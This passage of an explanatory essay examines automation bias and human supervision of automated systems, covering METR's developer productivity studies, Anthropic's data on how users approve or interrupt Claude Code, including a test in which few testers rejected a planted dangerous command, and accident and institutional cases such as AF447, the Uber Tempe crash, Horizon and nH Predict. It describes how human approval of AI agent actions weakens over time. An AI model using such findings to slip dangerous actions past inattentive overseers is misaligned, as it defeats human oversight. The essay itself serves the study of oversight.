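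Over-reliance ranked 20th, but the experts still gave it, like every other risk on the list, at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, such as more than a million deaths or losses above $100 billion. Their estimates assumed that practical, cost-effective precautions were in place. Those probabilities may be too high. Saeri and colleagues note that people who volunteer for surveys on AI risk may be unusually worried, and that specialists often give extreme outcomes higher odds than skilled forecasters do.

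The category also fits workplace over-reliance poorly. It includes emotional dependence on chatbots, criminals exploiting users' trust, and inappropriate use of AI in a medical emergency. The experts rated people becoming "cognitively enfeebled" under loss of human agency instead. Harm from believing a false AI answer could fall under false or misleading information, which ranked fifth by severity. The study therefore provides little evidence about how dangerous automation bias is at work.

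### Believing that AI saves time

People can't observe how long a task would have taken without AI, so they can only estimate how much time it saved them. In 2025 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, tested how accurate such estimates are. It recruited 16 experienced open-source developers, who supplied 246 tasks from their own projects, and randomly allowed or forbade AI on each task. The developers estimated afterwards that AI had cut their time by 20%, but tasks took 19% longer with it, according to a summary on Willison's weblog.

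The slowdown result is now dated, because it came from tools available between February and June 2025. METR began a new experiment that August with more developers and newer tools. METR (2026) considers the new data unreliable, mainly because many more developers declined to take part rather than work without AI. For example, if half of all developers would save 30% of their time with AI and the other half 5%, the average saving would be 17.5%. But if everyone in the first group refused to take part, the experiment would measure only 5%.

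METR thinks developers probably gained more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier, but calls its data "only very weak evidence" of how much more (quoted in Birchtree's *An update from the study that said devs were actually slower*, 2026). Bowley (2026), in *METR's developer productivity research*, warns against posts that present the update as proof of an 18% gain. Bowley also takes the developers' refusal to work without AI as a sign of how reliant they have become. The refusal could equally mean that the tools save them a lot of effort, and it does not show whether they could still do the work alone.

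The gap between developers' beliefs and METR's measurements is more relevant today than the slowdown, because people using newer software still can't see how long a task would have taken without it. However, METR's sample of 16 developers was small. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimates a 6% speed-up overall in the newer data, but 12% on tasks that developers had predicted AI would shorten substantially. They made those predictions before learning whether they could use AI. Developers may therefore have some sense of where AI helps, even if they misjudge how much.

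### How people supervise AI agents

Usage records avoid the problem of faulty memory. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses how people use Claude Code, an AI agent that edits files and runs commands for programmers. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked permission before each action by default. Users could turn these requests off, a setting Anthropic calls full auto-approve, and could interrupt the agent while it worked. A "turn" lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops.

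| | New users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full auto-approve | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (750 sessions) |
| Turns that the user interrupted | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Complacency could explain the first row, as users may have stopped paying attention after hundreds of uneventful sessions. Anthropic prefers the explanation that experienced users stop approving every step and instead watch the work as a whole, stepping in when something goes wrong. The higher rate of interruptions fits this explanation. Similarly, a manager may supervise a colleague better by reading the plan and checking the result than by approving every email.

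But interruptions could rise without supervision improving. Users who approve each action can stop the agent by refusing permission, but once they turn off permission prompts, they have to interrupt it. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks. Not every interruption corrects a mistake. In Anthropic's sample, 32% supplied missing technical context or corrections, while 17% happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

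The experienced users were also heavy users, who may have been readier than others to trust the agent from the start. The analysis covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and Anthropic published it in February, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by then had averaged about five a day.

*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) provides more direct evidence of complacency. Users approved 97% of permission requests, which Anthropic takes as a sign that many click through by reflex. That figure alone proves little, since a perfectly attentive user would also approve 97% if 97% of the actions were acceptable. The same users rejected 39% of the agent's proposed plans, so they may have been saving their attention for the decisions that mattered most.

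Anthropic also reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which comes closer to measuring vigilance. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% among testers who had already seen 50 or more requests. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a programmer at work. The group that had seen 50 or more requests may also have included more people who clicked quickly throughout. Anthropic published these results while replacing the requests with an automated check, which gave it a reason to present human approval unfavorably.

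If the results hold in ordinary work, they weaken both explanations of the rise in auto-approval. People who approve every action by hand may already be complacent, and users who turn off approval requests may give up a safeguard that caught only about one in seven dangerous commands.

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) gives some support to the idea of better supervision. In about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, people made roughly 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of those about how to do it. Each instruction from an expert in the task led to about 12 actions by the agent, compared with five for a novice. Among sessions that ran into trouble, 15% of experts' sessions still ended in success backed by firm evidence, such as passing tests, compared with 4% of novices'.

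Experts can apparently delegate more and still get better results. But an AI model rated both their expertise and their success from the transcripts, and it counted a tendency to correct the agent as one sign of expertise. People who supervised well were therefore more likely to be rated as experts. A session rated as successful can also contain a security flaw that nobody noticed.

Different data would help separate complacency from better supervision.

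| What to measure as users gain experience | If they become complacent | If they supervise better |
|---|---|---|
| Share of serious errors they catch, including planted ones | Falls | Stays the same or rises |
| Actions they allow without approval | Risky and harmless ones alike | Mostly actions that are easy to undo |
| Timing of interruptions | Often after the damage is done | Usually before it |
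| Faults that others find later in the finished work | Increase | Do not increase |

Researchers would have to follow the same people on tasks of similar difficulty, since a better agent or an easier job could also reduce faults. They would get stronger evidence by randomly assigning users either to approve each action or to monitor the work, if they also counted the errors that users failed to catch.

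Programming may be an unusually favourable case, because programmers can test code before releasing it. Anthropic cautions that the move away from approving each action may be slower or look different where checking a result takes as much expertise as producing it.

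## Accident investigations of people supervising automation

Usage records show how often people step in, but rarely what happens when they should have and didn't. Accident investigators can reconstruct such failures second by second from flight recorders, cameras and vehicle logs. They learn far more about one failure than an experimenter could.

### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. France's air accident investigator, the BEA, reconstructed the flight from its recorders, which searchers recovered from the seabed two years later.

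An aircraft measures its airspeed with Pitot probes, small tubes that face the oncoming air. According to BEA's *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), ice crystals probably blocked the probes while the plane was cruising at 35,000 feet. The measured speeds no longer agreed, so the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected. The flight controls also switched to a mode in which the computers no longer prevented a stall. In a stall, the wings meet the air at too steep an angle and lose lift, and the pilot has to lower the nose to recover. The captain had left the cockpit to rest about eight minutes earlier, so two copilots were in charge.

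| Time since the autopilot disconnected | Events |
|---|---|
| 0 s | One copilot takes the controls and raises the nose |
| 11 s | The other copilot says they have lost the speeds |
| 46 s | The stall warning begins to sound continuously; the pilot flying applies full thrust and keeps raising the nose |
| About 1 min | All three airspeed displays are correct again |
| About 1 min 37 s | The captain returns; the plane is falling at about 10,000 feet a minute |
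| About 2 min 10 s | The pilot flying lowers the nose, and the stall warning, which had stopped, starts again |
| 4 min 23 s | The plane hits the sea |

The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither copilot mentioned it. The warning then stopped although the stall was getting worse, because the system rejected angle readings whenever the measured speed fell below 60 knots. When the pilot lowered the nose, the measured speed rose and the warning came back, so the right action seemed to set off the alarm. By then it was probably too late to recover.

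The crew seem to have relied too much on one automated cue, the flight director, and too little on another, the stall warning. The flight director is a pair of crossbars on the main display that shows whether to raise or lower the nose. The bars disappeared and reappeared several times, and at the critical moment they indicated that the nose should be raised. BEA thinks the pilot probably tried to follow them, which would be a commission error. The stall warning was correct, but the crew did not act on it. Another alarm had been sounding for most of the previous 46 seconds, and two brief stall warnings at the start may have seemed false. The pilot may also have believed that the plane was flying too fast, or that this type of aircraft could not stall. Telling the crew to trust automation less might have helped with the flight director, but it would have made them even more likely to dismiss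 the stall warning.

BEA found that the copilots had no training in flying by hand or handling unreliable airspeed at high altitude. They had practised approaching a stall in only a few simulator sessions, at about 10,000 feet, when they knew the warning was coming. At cruising altitude the margin between normal flight and a stall is much smaller. Kahn and colleagues report a concern that Airbus's automatic protections were eroding pilots' skills. The training records fit at least as well with the copilots never having learned to fly by hand at high altitude. More practice at low altitude would not necessarily have taught them to do so.

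Better technology might also have prevented the accident. Airbus and Air France had already decided to replace this model of probe, and the airline modified its first aircraft two days before the crash. Europe's aviation regulator had reviewed the icing problem and decided not to make the replacement compulsory. The plane's computers detected that the speed readings disagreed but displayed no message saying so. The pilots saw only a rapidly changing list of other faults that resulted from the disagreement.

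More broadly, the BEA criticised the assumption that a crew would first steady the aircraft, then diagnose the fault and find the right procedure. On flight 447 the crew failed to steady the aircraft, which made the fault impossible to diagnose. The same moment of confusion caused both steps to fail, so they were not the separate safeguards they appeared to be.

Boeing made a similar mistake with the 737 Max, two of which crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. It had added software, called MCAS, to help prevent stalls. Kahn and colleagues cite a review by the US safety board, which found that pilots had not responded to unintended MCAS activation as Boeing had assumed in its hazard analysis. The safeguard made the aircraft less safe, which supports the claim that adding a technical control can do harm. Here the harm arose because MCAS acted on a faulty sensor reading and Boeing had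 not told pilots enough about the software, not because people relaxed.

### The Uber test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own driving system, and an employee sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) describes the sequence of events in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

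| Time before impact | Uber's software | The operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 s | Has not yet detected the woman | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 s | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 1.5 s | Keeps changing the classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object | Looking down |
| 1.2 s | Predicts a collision and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 0.2 s later |
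| 0.2 s | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 s | Hands over control | Starts to steer left |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The software had tracked her for more than five seconds, but each time it reclassified her, it discarded the record of where she had been, so it could not determine that she was crossing. Uber's engineers had also not designed it to account for people crossing outside a crosswalk, although the company trained its operators to watch for such people and operators told investigators that they encountered them routinely.

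Uber had added the one-second suppression of emergency braking because it feared that false alarms would make the car brake violently. After that second, the system would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision, not just to reduce its severity. Volvo's own emergency braking switched off whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two used the same radar frequencies and the brakes could not prioritise between their commands. When Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movement and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly.

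The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving on public roads, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds straight. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the woman or reduce the force of the impact. It called the long distraction a typical effect of automation complacency. People also use phones in ordinary cars, so this crash alone is not enough to show that automation caused her to break the rule. But a driver in an ordinary car could not look away from the road for 26 seconds and expect to stay on it, so automation at least allowed the habit to continue.

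Uber originally put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. In autumn 2017 it gave both jobs to one person, which allowed it to run more cars. A camera filmed the operator, but managers rarely checked the recordings, and usually did so only after someone reported a possible violation. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings before the crash. The division had no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety.

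The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, ineffective supervision and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed all three to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited the woman's decision to cross there, possibly affected by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

The crash shows that an organisation can switch off technical controls and rely on a person instead. It is poor evidence that such controls don't work, since working controls would probably have saved the woman's life. After the crash, Uber and Volvo solved the radar and braking conflicts, so the technical obstacles were not permanent. Uber also removed the one-second suppression, put a second person back in the car and began monitoring operators' attention as they drove. When testing resumed, it was limited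 to a one-mile loop at up to 25 mph. Uber made so many changes at once, and drove so little afterwards, that its later record could not show which changes helped.

### Tesla's software remedy

Tesla's Autopilot steers a car within its lane and keeps its distance from the traffic ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road. Unlike Uber's operators, Tesla drivers need no special training. Kahn and colleagues describe an investigation of nearly a thousand crashes by the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. The agency found at least 13 fatal crashes in which foreseeable driver misuse apparently played a part, and concluded that Autopilot's design did not do enough to keep drivers engaged.

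NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) records that Tesla, after discussions with the agency, issued a recall in December 2023 for every model with any version of Autopilot. The remedy was a software update that made warnings more prominent, added checks when drivers switched on automatic steering, and suspended the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention. The recall is an unusually direct test of whether a technical control can correct inattention, because Tesla changed the software on about two million cars without changing how it trained their drivers.

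The update reached 2,007,492 of the 2,031,220 recalled cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Its effect on drivers is much less clear. In April 2024 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate. Hawkins, in *Tesla vehicles kept crashing even after the Autopilot software updates, NHTSA says*, reports at least 20 crashes after the recall. Auto Dealer Today adds that some of the agency's own tests had raised concerns, and that drivers had to opt in to part of the remedy and could reverse it. That part therefore gives little protection to inattentive drivers, who need it most.

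The 20 crashes show that the update did not eliminate the problem, but it may still have reduced it. For example, if the same cars would have had 40 such crashes over that period without the update, it halved the number. Finding out would require comparing the number of similar crashes per mile driven with Autopilot on before and after the update. NHTSA does not appear to have published a conclusion by late 2026. Tesla could have learned much more by sending the update to a random half of its cars a few weeks early and comparing how often drivers in each half looked away from the road.

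Two other investigations of Tesla software provide no evidence on whether the Autopilot update made drivers more attentive. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports that the agency closed its investigation of a feature for moving a car remotely after Tesla improved obstacle detection. The incidents were infrequent and minor. In March 2026 the agency moved its investigation of the more advanced Full Self-Driving system to a stage that typically precedes a potential recall.

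### Patriot and AEGIS

The US Army's Patriot and the US Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and can fire at them. Both have settings ranging from manual identification to automatic firing unless a person intervenes. Kahn and colleagues compare them because the Army and Navy wrote very different rules for similar automation.

The US Army's 2002 guidance made automatic engagement the default for the Patriot missile system, because crews have very little time to respond to a ballistic missile. Crew training stressed repeated drills over judgement, and Patriot's success in the 1991 Gulf War had encouraged confidence in the system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot was involved in three friendly-fire incidents. In two of them it misidentified coalition aircraft, and three people died. In some incidents the system was not in automatic mode, and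 a person confirmed the wrong target. This approval added little protection, because the crew had learned to act quickly and trust the system.

The Navy gave people a larger role. Several qualified sailors take part in identifying an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned that the equipment for recognising friendly aircraft might malfunction. But in 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing nearly 300 people. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's AEGIS system had correctly identified it as a climbing civilian aircraft. The crew, who were also fighting Iranian boats, reported a descending military aircraft.

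The comparison suggests that rules and training influence which mistakes people make, but not that the Navy's approach is safer. A sceptical crew disregarded correct information and killed far more people than the trusting crews did. Scepticism about a machine also doesn't necessarily make people slower to fire. Under the Navy's manual, crews who were short of time and could not get the right response from an aircraft were to assume it was hostile. Patriot and AEGIS crews also faced different threats in different wars. The Navy manual appeared three years after the airliner was shot down, so it can't show what the Vincennes crew had learned.

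### Who takes the blame

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used Air France 447 as a main example in her 2019 paper *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in an automated system the nearest human operator can absorb the moral and legal responsibility for a failure, which protects the technology and its makers. The operator may take most of the blame despite having only limited control. Adelard's "liability sink", described earlier, is much the same idea.

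The Uber case fits the argument fairly well. Arizona prosecutors decided in 2019 that the company was not criminally liable. They charged the operator, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She was partly to blame, because she had broken an important rule and could probably have prevented the death. But before the crash, Uber had caught 18 other operators breaking its phone policy. It retrained nine and dismissed nine, yet still put only one person in each car and rarely checked the recordings. Treating each violation as a personal failing may have hidden how hard it was to stay attentive in that job.

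In May 2026 a French appeals court found Air France and Airbus guilty of manslaughter over the 2009 crash of flight AF447, reversing their 2023 acquittal. AFP's *Air France, Airbus convicted of manslaughter in 2009 Paris-Rio crash* (2026) quotes the court as holding them "solely and entirely responsible". According to Airways' *Air France, Airbus Found Guilty in AF447 Crash*, the judges believed the companies could have prevented the accident by dealing sooner with known risks, including probe icing and inadequate pilot training. The court fined each company €225,000, the maximum. Insurance Journal's *Airbus, Air France Found Guilty of Manslaughter Over 2009 Atlantic Crash* (2026) reports that the president of the victims' association said the ruling had "rehabilitated" the pilots.

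The conviction is not final. Airbus' *AF447 Flight* (2026) announced an appeal to France's highest court, and Air France is appealing too. Still, the ruling shows that blame does not always stay with the operator, although shifting it took 17 years. But "solely and entirely" is as incomplete an account of what caused the crash as blaming only the pilots, whose control inputs caused the stall. Courts decide who is legally responsible, while BEA and NTSB investigate to prevent future accidents and do not assign liability. An organisation that confuses assigning liability with preventing accidents may replace the operator and change nothing else.

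### Rare failures and aviation's safety record

Investigators know how the flight ended, which makes warnings look clearer than they were. A stall alarm seems unmistakable to anyone who knows that the plane is stalling. BEA partly guarded against hindsight by reconstructing what the pilots could see and by studying other crews who had lost their airspeed readings in cruise. Those crews also tended to regard the stall warning as false, so the reaction on flight 447 was not unique to its pilots.

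Accident investigations leave out the accidents that people or automation prevent. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Across all its test sites, the company recorded 37 earlier crashes and incidents in autonomous mode, and in 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car. Those figures do not include the times when an operator took over and no crash or incident followed, so the Tempe crash is not enough to judge how reliable human supervision was.

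Most of these systems also did not use machine learning. The A330's autopilot and the two missile systems followed rules that engineers had written. Uber's and Tesla's systems do use machine learning to recognise what is around the car, but the Tempe crash still depended partly on written rules, such as the one that discarded the woman's earlier positions. The accidents are therefore better evidence about how people supervise automation than about how often modern AI fails.

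The strongest objection to drawing general lessons from these investigations is that flying became much safer as automation spread. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torres estimated in 2024 that a passenger's risk of being killed on a commercial flight fell roughly 39-fold, from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. If automation usually did more harm through inattention and lost skills than it prevented, this record would be very hard to explain.

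But other things changed along with automation. Engines became more reliable, and aircraft gained devices that warn pilots of nearby terrain and other planes. Airlines adopted better simulators and trained crews to question one another. Pilots began to report mistakes confidentially, and regulators required changes after accidents. BEA alone made 41 recommendations after flight 447, on subjects including stall training, cockpit displays and the supervision of airlines. These technical and organisational improvements happened over the same decades, so the overall trend cannot show how much each contributed.

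Automation can also prevent many accidents while causing a few new ones. Suppose, with invented numbers, that it prevents 90 out of 100 accidents but adds 5 in which pilots take over badly. The total falls from 100 to 15, and a third of those involve a bad takeover. Someone who read only the reports on those 15 might conclude that automation was dangerous, although it had cut accidents by 85%. Training that halved the bad takeovers would still reduce the 15 accidents by a sixth.

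Aviation's record also comes from an industry that licenses its pilots and regularly tests them on the specific aircraft they fly. The crew of flight 447 had met these requirements, but their training still had a serious gap. Tesla gave its drivers a written summary of the software update, which they did not have to read.

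## Cases in which organisations set aside expert judgement

The pilots of flight 447 and the Uber operator failed to notice what was going wrong. In other failures somebody noticed the error and objected, but the organisation acted on the automated output anyway. Automation bias does not explain these cases well, because the people who knew the facts best did not believe the output.

### Horizon and the sub-postmasters

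Horizon is accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to the UK Post Office, which began installing it in branches in 1999. It follows rules that programmers wrote and is not AI. Sub-postmasters, the self-employed people who run most branches, entered their transactions, and Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold. If a branch held less, the Post Office usually treated the shortfall as a debt the sub-postmaster had to repay, and sometimes as a crime. In most of the prosecutions, the Post Office was the alleged victim, the investigator and the prosecutor.

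Many sub-postmasters knew they had taken nothing, but they had to declare balanced accounts to keep trading. They could pay the shortfall themselves or dispute it through a helpline, where many say staff told them nobody else had the problem. Those who signed accounts they knew to be wrong risked a charge of false accounting.

Fujitsu's engineers knew the Horizon software had faults. Richard Roll, who supported Horizon in the early 2000s, told the High Court in 2019 that his team regularly dealt with software errors and could change a branch's data without the sub-postmaster knowing. The Post Office had publicly denied that such changes were possible. In 2010, staff from both organisations discussed a bug that made branch accounts disagree with central records. Their notes listed the risks of publicity, including its effect on court cases in which sub-postmasters disputed Horizon's figures.

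Seema Misra went on trial that October, and the Post Office did not tell her lawyers about the bug. She was eight weeks pregnant when the judge sent her to prison on her son's tenth birthday, as Lord Arbuthnot recalled in a debate collected in Parallel Parliament's *All 2 Lord Beamish contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026).

The law also favoured computer evidence. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required anyone relying on computer evidence in a criminal case to show that the computer was working properly, or that any fault had not affected the output. Parliament repealed it in 1999 on the Law Commission's recommendation, and courts have since presumed that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Arbuthnot says the Post Office had asked for the repeal to make its prosecutions easier, while Computer Weekly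 describes the effect on sub-postmasters as unintentional.

Mason writes in *The presumption that computers are reliable* that a defendant can in principle rebut this presumption with fairly little evidence, and that the prosecution must then prove the computer was reliable. But sub-postmasters could not easily get even that evidence, because the Post Office and Fujitsu held the fault records.

The presumption also makes it easy to confuse how often a system works with how often it is right when it reports something unusual. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 10,000 branches balance their accounts every month and the software creates a false shortfall once in 10,000 balances. The software works 99.99% of the time but still produces 12 false shortfalls a year. If dishonest sub-postmasters cause another 12, half the shortfalls that reach an investigator are false.

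The old rule may not have prevented the convictions. Lord Beamish told the Lords about a Northumberland postmistress whom the Post Office prosecuted in 1998, when section 69 was still in force. A Fujitsu engineer gave evidence for the prosecution at Misra's trial, so the Post Office could often have found a witness to vouch for the system. Hiding known faults would have undermined both the old rule and the one that replaced it.

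In December 2019 the High Court found that the early version of Horizon was "not remotely robust" and that its bugs could cause shortfalls. The Court of Appeal quashed 39 convictions in 2021, and Parliament overturned hundreds more in 2024. Sir Wyn Williams, who chairs the public inquiry, published the first volume of its final report in July 2025. According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, he found that about 1,000 sub-postmasters had been wrongly prosecuted and convicted, and that there was a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves as a result. He also found that Post Office bosses maintained the system was accurate when they should have known it was faulty.

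The Post Office now accepts much of this. Its chair, Nigel Railton, said in a statement (Post Office, 2025) that many people had made harmful choices over two decades and that the Post Office "did not listen to postmasters". A later statement, *We apologise unreservedly*, put the compensation paid so far at over £1.2 billion, to 9,100 people. Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again* said the rest of the inquiry's report could not appear before September 2026, and considered even that date unlikely.

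The presumption has remained in force since the scandal. The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence on reforming it in January 2025. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records that in February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti proposed restoring section 69 but withdrew the amendment. In March she proposed a milder amendment, which would have abolished the presumption but still admitted unchallenged computer evidence. She withdrew that too, because the minister preferred to act through court rules.

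Successive governments have resisted changing the law because almost every criminal case now involves computer evidence, and proving that each computer worked would cause delays. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record the same concern about requiring proof "in every case". This is a good argument against restoring section 69, but a weaker one against Chakrabarti's second amendment, which would have required proof only after a reasonable challenge. Arbuthnot pointed out in the March debate, published on Parallel Parliament, that France, Germany and India have stricter rules and their courts still function.

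In May, the committee approved draft rules for ministers to discuss with the peers. The draft was meant to help courts apply existing law on hearsay, not to remove the presumption. In June, the committee made *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, most of which took effect on 5 October. These rules do not change the law on computer evidence, so the presumption appears to remain in force in late 2026.

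### nH Predict and the length of a nursing-home stay

After a fall or a stroke, an older American may leave hospital for a nursing home that provides daily therapy. If the patient has a Medicare Advantage plan, a private version of the US public insurance for older people, the insurer decides how long to pay for this care. The company naviHealth, which UnitedHealth Group bought in 2020, used an algorithm called nH Predict to estimate how many days of care a patient would need by comparing that patient with earlier ones.

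In November 2023 the health news site STAT, drawing on internal documents and former employees, reported that naviHealth managers had told staff to keep patients' stays within 3% of the algorithm's estimates, and later within 1%. Staff who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If the 1% target applied to a person's whole caseload, someone with 50 patients and an average estimate of 20 days could exceed the 1,000 predicted days by only 10, so one patient who needed ten extra days would use up the entire allowance.

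The families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth that month. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and ankle in 2022. His family say the insurer stopped paying for his therapy after 19 days, although the people treating him thought he still needed it. They say they spent about $150,000 on his care over the following year.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. It says the tool helps staff tell families and care providers what help a patient may need, and that decisions follow Medicare's criteria and the terms of the patient's plan. This could be literally true even if the tool's estimates had a large influence on decisions, because a person could sign every refusal while managers judged them by how closely patients' stays matched the estimates.

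| Claim | Basis | Status |
|---|---|---|
| UnitedHealth's insurer refused 10.9% of requests for post-hospital care in 2020 and 22.7% in 2022 | Company data in a 2024 US Senate report | Established |
| Staff had targets tied to the algorithm's estimates | STAT's documents and interviews | Reported, but not established in court |
| The estimates replaced doctors' judgement | The families' lawsuit | Alleged, and denied by the company |
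| More than 90% of the algorithm's refusals were wrong | The families' lawsuit, based on successful appeals | Alleged, and not supported by the appeals alone |

The algorithm did not necessarily cause the rise in refusals. Many insurers relaxed their approval rules early in the pandemic, which may have made the 2020 refusal rate unusually low.

The 90% figure is the share of appealed refusals that were later reversed, and the families say only about 0.2% of patients appeal. Out of 100,000 refusals, that would mean 200 appeals and 180 reversals. Nobody knows how many of the other 99,800 refusals were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, but some may be too ill to do so.

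A federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the families' claims in February 2025, largely because Medicare law overrides state-law claims. He let two continue, for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith, because they concern whether UnitedHealth kept its written promise that clinical staff and physicians would make the decisions. No court appears to have decided whether the algorithm determined anyone's coverage.

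The company's records may not show how accurate the estimates were. If a patient goes home on day 17 because payment stops that day, an estimate of 17 days looks correct. Finding out whether it was too short would require tracking what happened to the patient afterwards, such as any falls or returns to hospital.

### Alerts that nurses have to answer

Adam Hart and Melissa Beebe, the nurses in the sepsis cases described earlier, worked under rules that called for treatment when an alert fired. A rule that only requires staff to evaluate every alert can also do harm. Elven Mitchell, whose hospital has such a rule, told Scientific American that false alarms draw nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. His employer, Kaiser Permanente, replied that its tools support clinicians, who still make the decisions, and that it tests and monitors them rigorously. Both accounts can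 be true if nurses can decide on treatment but must still respond to each alert.

Beebe's hospital, UC Davis, also tried a chest sensor called BioButton on cancer patients. Managers told nurses that it could help detect bleeding in the brain early. Beebe objected that the sensor measured heart rate, temperature and breathing, which change late in such a stroke, but not earlier signs such as slurred speech or difficulty waking. She felt that managers saw nurses who asked questions as resistant to technology. The hospital dropped the device after about a year because its alerts had no clear advantage over existing monitoring.

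Nurses are likely to remember the alerts that were most obviously wrong, so their accounts cannot show how often alerts are wrong. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan measured this in 2021 for the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of US hospitals used. They compared its scores with the outcomes of 38,455 hospitalisations, using an alert threshold within the range Epic recommended.

| | Patient had sepsis | Patient did not | Total |
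|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model detected 33% of the sepsis cases (843 of 2,552), and 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis (843 of 6,971). Only 183 of the patients it correctly flagged had not received timely antibiotics from their doctors, which is about one in every 38 of all the patients it flagged.

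A nurse could not have worked this out at the bedside. The 1,709 missed cases produced no alert, and a doctor who diagnosed one had no reason to check whether the software had flagged it. Even false alarms are hard to count, because a diagnosis may come days later, after the patient has moved to another ward. Someone who learned the outcome of 25 alerts would expect three to be correct. With a model twice as precise, they would expect six, but would still see three or fewer about 12% of the time by chance. Sánchez similarly distinguishes an obvious contradiction, which clinicians can recognise in one patient, from a model's poor performance across many patients, which routine use did not reveal in this case.

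Epic objected that the study ignored the tuning that hospitals should do before using the model. It also told Scientific American that studies in clinical settings had found better outcomes with the model, and that the second version it has released performs better. The Michigan study covered one health system and measured accuracy, not harm to patients. It does not show that nurses were right about any particular alert.

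A flagged patient was nearly twice as likely to have sepsis as the average patient in the study (12% compared with 6.6%). That may justify requiring a prompt assessment, but not giving fluids automatically.

### Why people follow outputs they think are wrong

In the experiments with planted errors, some professionals abandoned a correct view after seeing wrong advice. The people in these three cases could keep their view and still have good reason not to act on it. An employee who thinks only of the personal consequences departs from an output if

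*p* · *F* > *D* + (1 − *p*) · *W*

where *p* is how likely the employee thinks it is that the output is wrong, and *F* is the cost to them of following a wrong output. *D* is the cost of departing from an output even when they are right, such as a missed target or an argument with a supervisor, and *W* is the extra penalty if they depart and turn out to be wrong.

Suppose *D* is 10 and *W* is 50. If the employee would also lose 50 by following a wrong output (*F* = 50), they depart from the output when they are more than 60% sure it is wrong. But if a protocol protects anyone who follows it, so that *F* is only 5, they never depart from the output, even when they are certain it is wrong.

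| Who could depart from the output | What it might cost them | What protected them if they followed it |
|---|---|---|
| A Post Office investigator | Less money recovered, and doubt about earlier convictions | Courts presumed that the computer worked |
| A naviHealth employee | A missed target and possible dismissal, as STAT reported | Few patients appealed |
| A nurse | A dispute with a supervisor, or finding a physician to approve an override | The protocol required the treatment |

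The evidence for these consequences varies. A former Post Office investigator told the inquiry that recovering money counted towards staff bonuses, but this does not show what motivated others. Hart refused the order despite the consequences, and some people will do the same when a patient is in front of them. An investigator reading a file, or an employee reviewing a nursing-home stay from a distance, is less likely to see the harm.

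These incentives also hide the problem from managers. If staff almost never depart from a system's output, the organisation has few examples of cases where they were right to do so, and managers can mistake compliance for agreement. Some nurses in the union survey described earlier could not override an algorithm when they disagreed with it, so a record of their actions would not have shown that they disagreed.

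### When limiting discretion improves decisions

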